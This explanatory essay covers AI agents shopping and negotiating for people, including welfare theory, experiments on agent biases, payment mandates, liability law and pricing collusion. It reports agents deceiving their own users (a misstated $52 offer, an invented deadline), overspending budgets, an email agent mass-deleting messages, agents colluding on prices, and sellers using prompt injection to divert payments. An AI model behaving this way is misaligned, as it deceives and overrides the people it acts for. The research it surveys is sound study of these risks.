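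A controller could also change what people are willing to pay. If an advertising campaign raised the price of a loaf from 3 to 5, ten loaves would be worth 50, more than the appliances. The measured goal would rise by a quarter, but people would have nothing more of what they wanted before the campaign. McAllester asks whether automated pursuit of the goal might have weaknesses as the economy evolves, but doesn't mention this one.

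The model is also static. Suppose the machine's ten chips go into a power station that raises the electricity supply from 10 units to 30, starting the next day. People lose five appliances once but could gain ten every day afterwards. If the chips only go into a machine that buys more chips, people lose five appliances every day. The machine could bid 6 in either case, so the bid can't be used to tell them apart.

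Finally, the model is linear, so doubling every input doubles the output. Suppose instead that the chip line uses one unit of electricity a day just to start up. The remaining nine units make four and a half appliances, worth 36, which is still better than bread worth 30. But at shadow prices of 4, the chip maker earns 18 and pays 22 for electricity. An agent told to make a profit would close the line, and people would get the bread instead. The chip maker could stay open by charging more than 4 for a chip, but then it would have market power, which the theory assumes away. Koopmans called such increasing returns the most conspicuous limitation of the linear approach. They are common in an automated economy, because a chip factory or an AI model costs a lot to create and little to run for one more customer.

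### When agents do the buying

So far people have done their own shopping. If agents shop for them, the prices that guide production reflect the agents' choices, and McAllester's votes become proxy votes. Perrier's *Post-AGI Economies*, the 2026 restatement of the first welfare theorem, deals with this. In symbols, the delegation gap of an agent $d$ is

$$D(d) = U_d - W$$

where the agent's objective $U_d$ and the principal's welfare $W$ both depend on what the principal ends up with.

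Suppose one kettle is worth 10 to a woman and another is worth 7. Her agent scores the better one at 9 and the worse one at 11, so the gaps between its scores and her values are −1 and +4. The agent buys the worse kettle and she loses 3. Perrier proves that, at given prices, the loss can't exceed the gap on the option the agent chose minus the gap on the best option, here 4 − (−1) = 5. This bound is at most twice the largest gap, in either direction, on anything she could afford. The harm comes from gaps that differ between options, so an agent that overrates everything by 50 points does none, because it still ranks the options as she does.

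The bound covers one household's purchases at fixed prices, but not the distortion of prices when many agents share a bias. It also requires the agent's score and the woman's welfare to be on a common scale, and there is no agreed way to do that. Experimenters can still compare agents' choices with what people wanted, which gives some idea of the damage.

Agents can hire other agents. If a household assistant scores the worse kettle at 9, and the shopping agent it hires scores it at 11, the first step adds 2 to the woman's own 7 and the second adds another 2. The steps sum to the final gap of 4:

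$$U_{d_n} - W = (U_{d_1} - W) + (U_{d_2} - U_{d_1}) + \dots + (U_{d_n} - U_{d_{n-1}})$$

Adding up each agent's gap from the woman's welfare would count the assistant's error twice, giving 2 + 4 = 6. Errors in opposite directions cancel, so a long chain isn't necessarily worse than a short one. But if every agent adds to the same bias, such as a preference for sponsored products, the bias grows with each link.

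### Seven conditions

Perrier's theorem is that a competitive equilibrium is still Pareto efficient if seven conditions hold. Two are close to the classical ones: everybody takes prices as given, and there is always some small change that a person would prefer. The other five are:

1. Before trading starts, somebody settles which AI systems, if any, count as having welfare of their own.
2. Every right that affects someone's welfare has a price, an assigned holder or legal protection.
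3. Each agent pursues its principal's welfare exactly, or a priced correction leads it to choose what the principal would have chosen.
4. Nobody can alter another's beliefs, preferences or autonomy without paying for it or answering to rules that govern it.
5. Every exchange carries priced information about origin, quality, liability and alignment.

The proof is the classical one applied to a longer list of goods, so the conditions are the substantive part. The third is the hardest to meet. Hadfield and Koh compare spelling out everything a person would prefer to writing a complete contract, which is generally infeasible. The alternative is to correct the agent's choices. A penalty of 3 on the worse kettle would lower the agent's score for it to 8 and make the agent buy the better one. But whoever sets the penalty has to know which kettle is better for her, and at that point they could almost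 choose it for her themselves. Perrier suggests legal liability, audits and disclosure of how developers trained the agent. These don't require anyone to judge each purchase, but they would only narrow the gap, and the theorem requires an exact correction.

In theory, the fourth condition rules out the bread campaign. The fifth fails when AI can forge certificates well enough that real and counterfeit medicine sell at the same price. When a condition fails, the outcome may still be efficient, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

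The example of the machine that bought the chips shows a different weakness. In Perrier's framework, an AI system that chooses what to buy either acts for somebody whose welfare counts or has welfare that counts itself. If it acts for a rich owner, ten chips and no food can be efficient, because fewer chips would leave the owner worse off. The same is true if the machine's own welfare counts. If it spends its own money for nobody's benefit, the theorem doesn't cover it. And all seven conditions can hold while people go without food because they have too little money.

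McAllester also puts fairness aside, but says prices would better reflect what people value if everyone had the same basic income. In classical theory, it is enough to transfer the money first and leave the rest to the market. Perrier's later *Post-AGI Economies*, on the second welfare theorem, finds that the standard argument for this needs its own conditions once some agents are too capable for institutions to check. One is about timing, since the market may not deliver the intended outcome if a seller's agent can change what people want after they receive the transfer but before they spend it. Another is that the law must directly protect rights that money cannot replace.

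Perrier doesn't show how to meet the conditions of either theorem, and hasn't established that an equilibrium meeting the first theorem's conditions exists. Perrier also leaves open how to design institutions when some of those conditions fail, as some would in any market that agents could enter today.

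## How well agents represent the people they act for

A woman asks her agent for a good kettle under $40, and the wrong one arrives. Perhaps she never mentioned that it had to be quiet. The model behind the agent may have a bias she doesn't know about, such as picking whatever is at the top of the page, or the shop may have arranged the page to exploit that bias. If the price was negotiable, she may also have paid more because the seller's agent haggled better than hers. An agent can pursue exactly what its principal wants and still get less of it because it is less skilled than the other side's agent.

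### What people leave out

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested agents by having them trade people's real belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted to negotiate. Each interview took less than ten minutes, and each employee got $100 to spend. Agents built from these interviews then listed items, haggled and closed deals on the office chat system without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods in person.

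One man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. It had correctly inferred his taste, but apparently not that he had no use for a second one.

Agents represent people less well when there is more to know about what they want, as in choosing a flatmate rather than a kettle. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Annie Liang in which AI copies of people search for good matches on their behalf. The copies can search an unlimited population with almost no effort, but each represents its person with small errors. When enough characteristics matter, a person does better by meeting just two candidates herself.

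One remedy is to let the agent ask its user what they want. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, tested this in seven negotiation games with eight models, most released in 2026. The agent either received a written description of its user's preferences and negotiated alone, or had to learn them by talking to the user, played by another model, GPT-5.6 Terra. The side with a user earned 13.7% more on average. An opening conversation alone raised earnings by 7.0%, while a user who only gave replies like "I'll leave it to you" did not raise them.

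The agents without a user already had the preferences in writing, so missing information can't explain the gain. Having a user seems to have made agents bargain harder. The gains were largest in games about agreeing a price or splitting a sum of money. There was no significant gain in the two games where players divided several kinds of goods that they valued differently. When two sides haggle over one price, each gains at the other's expense, so much of the advantage might disappear if both had a user.

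During the conversations, agents misled or pressured their own users in 14.3% of games. A language model identified these cases, so the exact rate is uncertain. One agent reported an offer of $52 when the other side had offered $48. Another said it would close the deal unless the user objected within two minutes, although the game had no time limit. This behaviour was not correlated with payouts, so a user who checks only the final price wouldn't notice it.

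How much an agent achieves in a conversation also depends on the person. *HAS-Bench* (July 2026), a test of people and agents working together, reports that changing only the simulated user's personality moved the success rate in bargaining by as much as 63 percentage points.

### First offers and top rows

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft simulated a market with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, each with its own agent. If a customer wanted crispy flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music, her agent searched for restaurants, asked their agents about prices and amenities, and paid for one of the orders they proposed. An order was worth twice the average price of the items if it met all her requirements, and nothing otherwise. The researchers could therefore calculate the best possible result and compare the agents' results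 with it.

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to that ideal when the researchers gave each agent the three best-matching businesses. Agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, but the commercial models still beat a simple rule of buying from the cheapest business with the right menu.

The agents' main weakness was a bias toward the first proposal they received, which they chose 60 to 100% of the time. They hardly ever chose the third. Even GPT-4.1, the least biased, took the first contractor's offer in 60% of cases and the third in 13.3%. Taking the first acceptable offer does little harm when all the offers are similar. But if most customers' agents behave this way, a restaurant gains more from replying faster than from improving its food or lowering its prices.

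When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it could probably have done better. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted them all, but this didn't improve its results. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents with a longer list talk to more unsuitable businesses and so get more bad early offers, which they may accept without waiting for better ones. The researchers also think their market design may be partly responsible. Economists expect easier search to be one of the main benefits of agents, but a customer benefits little if the agent can't use the extra results.

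A product's position on the page also affects whether agents buy it. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop that showed eight products in two rows of four. They randomised the positions, labels, prices and ratings in 500 versions of the page for each of eight kinds of product. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all favoured the top row. With Claude Sonnet 4, a product that sold 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner sold about five times as often in the middle of the top row.

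The researchers fitted a standard choice model, which gives each product a score and makes higher-scoring products more likely to sell. For Claude Sonnet 4, moving up a row adds 1.224 to the score, while multiplying the price by $k$ subtracts $1.623 \ln k$. The two effects cancel when

$$k = e^{1.224/1.623} \approx 2.1$$

so a seller in the top row could charge about twice as much without losing sales. The figure for GPT-4.1 is similar, while for Gemini 2.5 Flash the top row is worth only a 17% higher price. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. Replacing the page with a plain text list didn't remove the bias either.

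Some weaknesses are smaller in newer models. The latest models in this experiment almost always followed explicit instructions on budget, colour or brand. When one of several otherwise identical products was 1% cheaper, Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed it more than 63% of the time and GPT-4o more than 25%. GPT-4.1 missed a slightly cheaper product about 9% of the time. Models improved less consistently on ratings. Claude Sonnet 4 still missed a product rated 0.1 stars higher in 28.7% of trials.

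All of those models are at least a year old, but work from 2026 suggests that first offers still have too much influence. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) finds that agents on the other side of the market shift their opening offers towards the first offer, although they don't have to respond to it. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), higher opening prices from sellers generally led to higher final prices, and prices were lowest when the buyer made the first offer.

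Training can help agents represent people better. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes a seller's agent that faced three buyers, who opened with bids between $9.00 and $10.50. Before training, the agent committed to the $10.50 bidder and got 1.5% of the available gain. After training, it quoted the full list price of $34.99 to all three, found out who could afford more, and got 84.7%. This comparison comes from a single pair of transcripts, and the improvement came at the expense of a buyer, whose bid rose to $32.50.

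### Who arranges the page

A platform decides which products appear at the top and which get a badge. In the mock shop, an "Overall Pick" badge raised a product's chance of selection from 10% to 24.3% with Claude Sonnet 4, 19.9% with GPT-4.1 and 42.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A "Sponsored" label lowered it to between 8 and 9%. A platform that wanted to steer agents would therefore do better to sell endorsements than labelled ads. The researchers assigned the badges at random, so the badges contained no information about quality. On a real site they might, and an agent would then have good reason to consider them.

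A company that supplies the agent can also steer it directly by having it recommend sponsors' products. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that users can defeat these recommendations in twelve models with a prompt of about thirty tokens (roughly two dozen words), except when the sponsored products are harmful. The prompt only helps users who know they need it.

Sellers can target agents too. In the Magentic market, some businesses' descriptions included fake awards, invented reviews or scare stories about rivals. Others used prompt injection, hiding text in a description that looks like an instruction to the customer's agent. With GPT-4o and two small open models, prompt injection often diverted every payment to the cheating business. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to all these tricks, and GPT-4.1 mostly resisted them. Agents' vulnerability to crude manipulation has probably shrunk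 more than their other weaknesses.

Honest wording that happens to suit a particular model is harder to defend against because it contains no lie to detect. Allouah and colleagues asked a seller's agent to rewrite one product's description without inventing any features. On average, the product's market share rose by 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three quarters of the rewrites had no significant effect, but one phone case gained 23.6 points with no change to the case itself.

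Newer agents readily rewrite their own listings. *Toolflation* (2026) ran 20 markets in September 2026 in which agents sold software tools to other agents and could edit their own listings. Agents on five recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, changed their descriptions in 77 to 100% of their turns. The market's rules rejected 1,635 descriptions from the Claude Opus 5 agents as too long, over 760 turns. If every seller rewrites its listings this way, the advantages may cancel out and leave buyers with less informative descriptions.

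### When one side has a better agent

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models negotiate with one another on the prices of 50 real products from a set of electronics, vehicles and homes. Both agents received the retail price. The buyer's agent also received a budget, and the seller's agent an estimated wholesale cost.

When DeepSeek-R1, a strong model, acted for both buyer and seller, the average price was about $1.42 million, so expensive homes must dominate the result. Switching the buyer to a weaker model raised the price by 1 to 2%, and switching the seller to one lowered it by 7 to 14%. The seller's profit would fall by a larger percentage than the price, since the goods cost the same to supply.

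The agents also sometimes disobeyed simple budget limits. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, exceeded its budget in 11.8% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 6.3%, and DeepSeek-V3 in only 0.5%. OpenAI's o3 was the best negotiator overall but still exceeded its budget in 2.7% of cases.

Buyers with larger budgets got smaller discounts, partly because a buyer with a tiny budget can only close a deal at a large discount. But many agents also stopped haggling as soon as the price fell within their budget. Some told the seller their budget and then paid more than the retail price.

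Training may explain part of this. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) argues that developers have built agents around a single user, with the instinct to "help whoever you are talking to", and in a negotiation that is the other side. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) summarises earlier tests in which attempts to correct this through better instructions and further training led to a trade-off between leaking the principal's private limits and refusing too much.

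Project Deal repeated the comparison with newer models and with people whom the results would affect. Anthropic ran four copies of the office market at once. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, its best model at the time. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. Nobody knew which market would count until the end, when Anthropic revealed it was one of the all-Opus markets.

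| Opus compared with Haiku | Difference |
|---|---|
| Deals per person | about 2 more |
| Price of the same item, when selling | $2.68 higher |
| Price of the same item, when buying | $2.45 lower |
| Chance of selling an item | 7 points higher, not statistically significant |
| Perceived fairness, on a seven-point scale | 4.05 against 4.06 |

A difference of two or three dollars matters when the median price is $12. A broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. The price gaps may be somewhat too large, because they come only from completed deals and Opus may have picked better opportunities.

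The people who did worse didn't seem to notice. Employees ranked their results from all four markets. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their result with Opus and 11 preferred their result with Haiku, which could easily be chance. They may not have cared about a few dollars, and colleagues trading ping-pong balls are not typical shoppers. Still, if people can't tell that their agent is bad, they have no reason to switch, and competition won't drive bad agents out.

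People couldn't make up the difference with instructions either. Agents told to bargain aggressively didn't sell more often or buy more cheaply. They did sell at higher prices, but almost entirely because their owners had asked for more to begin with.

### From bad purchases to wrong prices

All these mistakes hurt individual buyers, but as Hadfield and Koh note, they distort prices only when they don't cancel out across the market.

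Suppose 1,000 people buy coffee through agents. At a price of $p$ per kilo, each wants $10 - p$ kilos a year, and growers supply $p$ kilos per buyer. The price settles at 5, and each person buys 5 kilos.

In the first case, the agents make random mistakes, and each is equally likely to buy 2 kilos too much or 2 kilos too little. The errors nearly cancel. Total demand typically ends up about 63 kilos ($2 \times \sqrt{1000}$) away from 5,000, which moves the price by about 0.03.

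Now suppose all the agents run on one model that overrates coffee, so that each buys 2 kilos more than its buyer wants at any price. Demand per buyer becomes $12 - p$, and the price rises to 6. Each buyer gets 6 kilos but would want only 4 at that price.

| | No errors | Random errors | Shared bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per kilo | 5 | about 5 | 6 |
| Kilos sold | 5,000 | about 5,000 | 6,000 |
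| Average buyer's gain | 12.5 | 10.5 | 6 |
| Growers' gain per buyer | 12.5 | 12.5 | 18 |

A buyer's gain is what the coffee is worth to her minus what she pays, and the growers' gain is their revenue minus their costs. Random errors waste slightly more overall than the shared bias, because they leave some people with too much coffee and others with too little. But the shared bias costs each buyer 6.5, compared with 2 for random errors, and most of that money goes to the growers. The bias, which comes from a flaw in a model, also leads growers to produce 1,000 extra kilos. Anyone who still buys her own coffee has to pay 6 too.

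Even random mistakes don't always average out. If 900 people want one kettle and 100 want another, and agents pick the wrong one 10% of the time, the popular kettle sells 820 units and the other sells 180. The makers of the less popular kettle would think almost twice as many people wanted it as actually do.

The mistakes of real agents are only partly independent. Every model that Bansal and colleagues tested preferred the first offer. The three models in the mock shop all favoured the top row but differed in which column they favoured, so their column biases would partly cancel out in a market with several suppliers of agents.

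The best measurements come from forecasting. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a correlation of 0.68 between the errors of agents running on the same model. If $\rho$ is the correlation, $n$ agents are worth

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Ten such agents are worth about 1.4, and by the same formula a thousand would be worth only about 1.5.

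Using different models may not help much. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions that such figures depend on what one counts as independence, since most models will get some hard questions wrong. That is a fair objection to blaming the models' similarity, but it matters less for prices, which are wrong whenever the errors point the same way, whatever the cause. A bigger reservation is that these correlations come from forecasting and may not carry over to shopping, where agents act for people with different tastes.

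People also give their agents different instructions. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) describes an experimental market in which people wrote the prompts for their negotiating agents. The results varied more than when people negotiated with each other. This suggests that agents won't all behave alike, though it doesn't fit easily with Project Deal, where instructions hardly mattered. Even if agents' errors vary widely, the price can still be wrong if those errors don't average out.

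### Compared with people on their own

Most of these experiments compare agents with an ideal shopper or a better agent, but someone deciding whether to use an agent needs to compare it with what she would do herself. Allouah and colleagues point out that people also favour the top of the page and trust endorsements. They did not run a comparison with people, but the agents' sensitivity to price was broadly similar to published estimates for human shoppers. People's mistakes are not independent either, since millions of people see the same advertisements.

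Agents' buying patterns can change much faster, though. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favoring the bottom row to favoring the top, and market shares shifted between products. A seller could lose many customers overnight even if what people wanted hadn't changed.

Even a weak agent can leave someone better off than having no agent. The owner of the folding bike would have got $27 less with Haiku than with Opus, but if she would never have got round to selling it herself, she would still have been $38 better off. In Anthropic's survey, 46% of participants said they would pay for a service like this. The company didn't run a market in which employees did their own haggling, so nobody knows whether they would have got better prices, or how many of the 186 deals would have happened without agents.

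Choosing not to use an agent may not protect people from other people's agents. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, changing the seller's model against a buyer on GPT-3.5 moved the average discount by up to 14.9 percentage points, while changing the buyer's model against a seller on GPT-3.5 moved it by only 2.6. If large shops adopt strong agents first, a customer who haggles for herself will face them too. She could then do better with a mediocre agent than with none, but still pay more than she did before either side had one.

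## Limits on what a single agent may spend and do

Banks, payment companies and regulators can restrict how much an agent spends, on what and with whose permission, and they can decide who pays for its mistakes, but they can't make it choose well.

### Caps and categories

The simplest control is a spending cap, with the bank or wallet refusing any payment above it. This check runs outside the model, so it works no matter what mistakes the agent makes. Zhu and colleagues tested negotiating agents and found that even the best sometimes overspent. A cap at the bank would have stopped those payments.

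A cap on single purchases isn't enough, because an agent stuck in a loop could stay under a limit of 120 and still buy ten pairs of shoes for up to 1,200. A monthly budget limits total spending, but somebody has to keep a running total. Neither limit prevents a bad purchase that is cheap enough. A cap can also raise the price paid if the agent accepts any price below it, as many of those negotiating agents did with their budgets.

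Category limits, such as allowing groceries but not gambling, depend on someone sorting purchases correctly. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had a language model sort 120 software tools by what they could do, such as spend money or delete things. If a user had banned one of these categories, the model's labels would have let through 14% of the tools that belonged in it and blocked 4% of those that didn't. Many of the tools were deliberately difficult cases, so the error rate may be lower in ordinary use.

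### One order through a signed mandate

A mandate is a signed record of what a user has allowed. Suppose a man tells his agent to buy "running shoes under 120, size 42, by Friday" and goes to work. Under AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the order would go roughly as follows:

1. The agent turns his sentence into conditions that a computer can check. "Size 42" becomes a list of item codes, say for three pairs at two shops, and "under 120" becomes a range for the payment.
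2. An ordinary program, not a language model, shows him the conditions. He approves them with a fingerprint, and the program signs them. This produces two open mandates, one for the goods and one for the payment, which only his agent can use.
3. The agent fills a cart, and the shop signs it.
4. The agent signs closed mandates for that exact cart and payment.
5. The company that holds his card details checks the payment against the range and releases a payment credential.
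6. The shop checks that the cart contains one pair from his list, charges him and returns a signed receipt.

The "by Friday" requirement is lost because none of the standard conditions covers delivery. They can limit when the payment happens, and the mandate can expire on Friday. Companies can define extra conditions, so a company could add one for the delivery date.

| What goes wrong | Do the standard checks stop it? |
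|---|---|
| The pair costs 135 | Yes |
| The agent puts two pairs in the cart | Yes |
| The agent picks a pair that isn't on his list | Yes |
| The list includes a size 41, and he doesn't notice | No |
| The shoes are on the list but bad for running | No |
| A third shop sells the same pair for 30 less | No |
| The shoes arrive on Tuesday | No |

A shop that isn't sure it can meet the request can ask the user to confirm, which might catch some of these mistakes. But how an agent works out what its user wants is outside the scope of AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*. The signature proves that the user permitted the purchase, not that it was a good one. It also doesn't protect him if someone has fed the agent false information beforehand, as *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) notes of an earlier version of AP2.

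AP2 also allows the company that supplies the agent to sign with its own key instead of the user's, and the same company may run the approval screen. In that case, a shop or bank has to take the company's word that the user agreed.

The design should help him bargain, because it sends his price limit to the payment companies. A shop that doesn't process its own payments need not learn that he would pay up to 120, as long as his agent doesn't mention it.

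No public trial seems to have measured whether people who use mandates end up with fewer wrong purchases than people who don't.

### Checking whose agent it is

A shop also needs to know whether the software placing an order is the man's agent. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), Andrew Shikiar calls for every agent to carry lasting cryptographic proof of what it is and who deployed it. Shikiar runs the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that is developing AP2, so he has an interest in how shops verify agents.

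Such proof would let a shop turn away impostors before a sale. It might also stop shops from turning away honest agents. The head of the Payments Association, a UK trade body, says fraud filters that look for human behaviour are misfiring on them. But a correctly identified agent can still choose badly. Identification could make things worse if it reveals which model the agent runs on. A product description that works on one model may have little effect on another, so the shop could tailor the description to each.

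### Asking a person first

The usual safeguard is for the agent to ask a person before making a doubtful purchase, at least above a certain amount. In August 2026, Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions. Eleven of the actions were necessary for the tasks they had given it. The other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond what they had asked.

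People who had to approve or refuse every action still approved 40.3% of the unrequested ones. They let the agent buy the lounge pass 32.4% of the time and $12 travel insurance 35.3% of the time. Some approvals were probably sensible, such as letting the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, which 88% allowed. Excluding that call, the overall approval rate falls to 32%.

Asking people for approval less often didn't make them more careful. When a language model approved the harmless actions and people saw 10 prompts instead of 18, they approved 46.1% of the actions they hadn't requested.

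Rules written in advance did even worse. One group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They picked "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and, when asked, approved two thirds of the actions they hadn't requested. Overall, they blocked about 40% of unrequested actions, compared with about 60% for people who reviewed everything. All the groups said they felt in control. Yan assigned some late recruits directly to the rule-writing group instead of at random, which weakens the comparison. No real money was at stake, so people may have been more relaxed than they would be at home.

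Eighteen decisions are too few to cause fatigue. Better evidence of it comes from people who use agents for programming and similar work. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent had blanket approval, which some users grant to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. Some reports involved both. People write such reports when something has gone wrong, so these numbers don't show how often approval fails. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners describe clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time.

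A shopping agent would ask for approval far less often, and requiring approval only above a set price reduces the number of requests further. With a threshold of $50, the man would have to approve the shoes but not a pair of socks. But twenty unwanted purchases at $12 each would also go through without his approval, so the agent needs a total budget as well.

Approval also has to be a step that the agent can't skip. *Trust Issues Could Make or Break Agentic Commerce* (Stewart Gloster, Dhamani and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Summer Yue, a director at Meta's superintelligence lab, told her email agent to confirm before acting. Her inbox was so large that the agent lost track of the instruction and began deleting messages in bulk. Under AP2, a shop must refuse an order without a valid mandate, so an agent that fails to ask can't complete the purchase.

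### After the purchase

Logs help only once somebody has a reason to read them. AP2's mandates and receipts can show what the user approved, what the shop sold and how much the user paid, but not why the agent chose that item. In Help Net Security's *As AI agents start making purchases, security teams must rethink risk*, Donald Kossmann, whose firm Chargebacks911 handles payment disputes, says companies should insist on logs that explain each choice. He worries about what he calls "intent drift", in which an agent stays within its permissions but no longer does what its user wants.

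The agent's explanation may not be reliable, though, since agents sometimes misled their users in the games that Pan and colleagues ran. A log of the options the agent saw would be more useful than its stated reasons, because a reviewer could check whether it passed over a better pair.

Revoking an agent's authority prevents further purchases but doesn't undo earlier ones, and the agent may have placed many orders before the user notices a problem. An expiry date ends the agent's authority even if nobody notices a problem, and AP2 recommends the shortest period in which the agent can finish its task.

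### Who pays for the wrong shoes

If the shoes are faulty or the shop misled the agent, the man has a claim against the shop. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces UK consumer law, states in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that a business is responsible for its AI agent just as it is for an employee, even if another company built the agent. A business that breaks the law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers.

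If the shop did nothing wrong and the agent just chose badly, he may still be able to send the shoes back. UK and EU law give people 14 days to change their minds about most online purchases, but not about hotel bookings or concert tickets for a fixed date. US federal law has no such general right, so an American would depend on the shop's returns policy.

Otherwise he has to ask his bank for the money, and the answer depends on whether he authorised the payment. Under the EU's payment services directive, PSD2, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it, according to Ashurst. In the UK, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons who specialises in AI says the main difficulty is deciding when an agent has exceeded its authority. The lawyer points to the rules in the Payment Services Regulations 2017 on consent, on keeping to the card issuer's terms, and on who bears the loss from unauthorised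 payments.

US Regulation E, which covers debit cards and bank transfers, treats a transfer as unauthorised if a person other than the consumer started it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit from it. It generally excludes transfers by someone to whom the consumer gave the card or login details, until the consumer tells the bank to stop that person's transfers. It is unclear how these rules apply to software.

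A mandate could therefore help or hurt him. If the agent paid 135, the signed limit of 120 would be good evidence that he never agreed. If it paid 110 for a pair that hurts his feet, the mandate would suggest that he did, and he would probably bear the loss unless he could return them. An instruction like "get me some decent shoes" would leave both sides arguing about what he had authorised.

Regulators have not settled these questions. The Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* found no specific guidance on liability when an agent orders too much, pays the wrong merchant or misreads its instructions. Payment Expert reported in March 2026 that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial firms, would consider whether agent payments need new rules. According to Linklaters, the UK Treasury then consulted on how consent, authentication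 and liability should change, and the consultation closed on 6 October 2026.

The CMA has suggested safeguards for companies that offer shopping agents. According to Ashurst, these include accepting liability for what the agent does and requiring the customer's confirmation.

The businesses involved don't agree on who should be liable either. Retail Gazette's *UK retailers raise severe concerns over rising agentic AI shopping risks* describes a survey that asked about a hypothetical dispute over a £2,000 purchase by an agent. 24% said liability would depend on the circumstances, 21% said it should be shared and 18% would put it on the AI vendor. Dispute and fraud rates for agent purchases would be more informative than opinions, but payment companies don't appear to have published any.

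### A duty of loyalty

The law could also impose a duty of loyalty on the company that supplies the agent. The company would then have to put the user's interests ahead of its own, as trustees must do for their beneficiaries.

The argument for such a duty is that users can't see when an agent is working for someone else. In *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), the CMA warns that an agent may not be a "faithful servant" and may steer people towards products that are more profitable but suit them less. Suppose two pairs of shoes fit the man's mandate, one that costs 95 and suits him better, and another that costs 115 and earns the agent's supplier a commission of 10. If the agent buys the more expensive pair, he pays 20 more for worse shoes, and no cap or signature check blocks the purchase. He won't return them, because he never learns about the other pair.

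According to the CMA, steering that harms consumers' economic interests is probably already illegal in the UK. A duty of loyalty could forbid the conflict of interest itself, so consumers wouldn't have to discover and prove the harm.

*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) argues that the existing system is good enough, because wrong purchases don't benefit the user, the seller, the bank or the AI company. Returns and chargebacks already deal with them, and shops can refuse orders from an agent that causes too many. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) also judges that current commercial practices "appear robust". The argument is convincing for mistakes that people notice, such as a size 41. But nobody complains about the pair at 115, and both the seller and the agent's supplier profit from it.

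A more serious objection is that courts would struggle to say what loyalty requires. The man's best interests might mean the cheapest pair, the most durable pair or no new shoes. A supplier worried about lawsuits might ask him to confirm everything, but people approve many things they never asked for. Commissions can also pay for agents that are free to users, so banning them might leave poorer people with a worse agent or none.

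The FCA's Consumer Duty requires financial firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, a standard that leaves much open to interpretation. Freshfields (2026), for example, asks whether the duty might oblige firms to support autonomous payments for customers who want them.

A ban on letting commissions influence the agent's choice would be easier to enforce, because no court would have to decide which shoes were best. An auditor could give the agent the same order hundreds of times and vary only the commission, much as Allouah and colleagues varied the badges in their mock shop. If the agent bought the more expensive pair more often when the commission on it was higher, the supplier would have broken the rule.

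### When every agent obeys

Even if these controls worked perfectly, they would apply to only one agent and one principal at a time. Two shops could each tell a pricing agent to maximise profit, and the agents might learn to keep the shoes' price at 119 instead of undercutting each other. The man's agent would then pay 119, even though every signature was valid and every agent had followed its instructions.

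A thousand investors could each tell an agent to sell a share if its price fell by 5%. Each sale would be within the limits that investor had set, but the first few could push the price down far enough to trigger the rest.

A woman who needs shoes for work but has only 30 to spend could sign a flawless mandate for that amount. If no shop sells a suitable pair for 30 or less, her agent will follow the mandate and buy nothing.

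## How pricing agents can raise prices together, and what stops them

Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers hold prices above the competitive level without an explicit agreement, for example when two shops' pricing agents keep shoes at 119 instead of undercutting each other. Prices then no longer reflect bids. Shoes become more expensive although neither demand nor production costs have risen, so fewer people can afford them and factories make fewer pairs.

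### Why neither shop cuts its price

Suppose the shoes cost each shop 80 a pair, and ten people a day buy a pair from whichever shop is cheaper. (In reality, the number of buyers would also depend on the price.) If both shops charge 119, they split the customers evenly and each makes a profit of 195 a day.

1. One agent cuts its price to 118. It sells all ten pairs that day and earns 380, which is 185 more than before.
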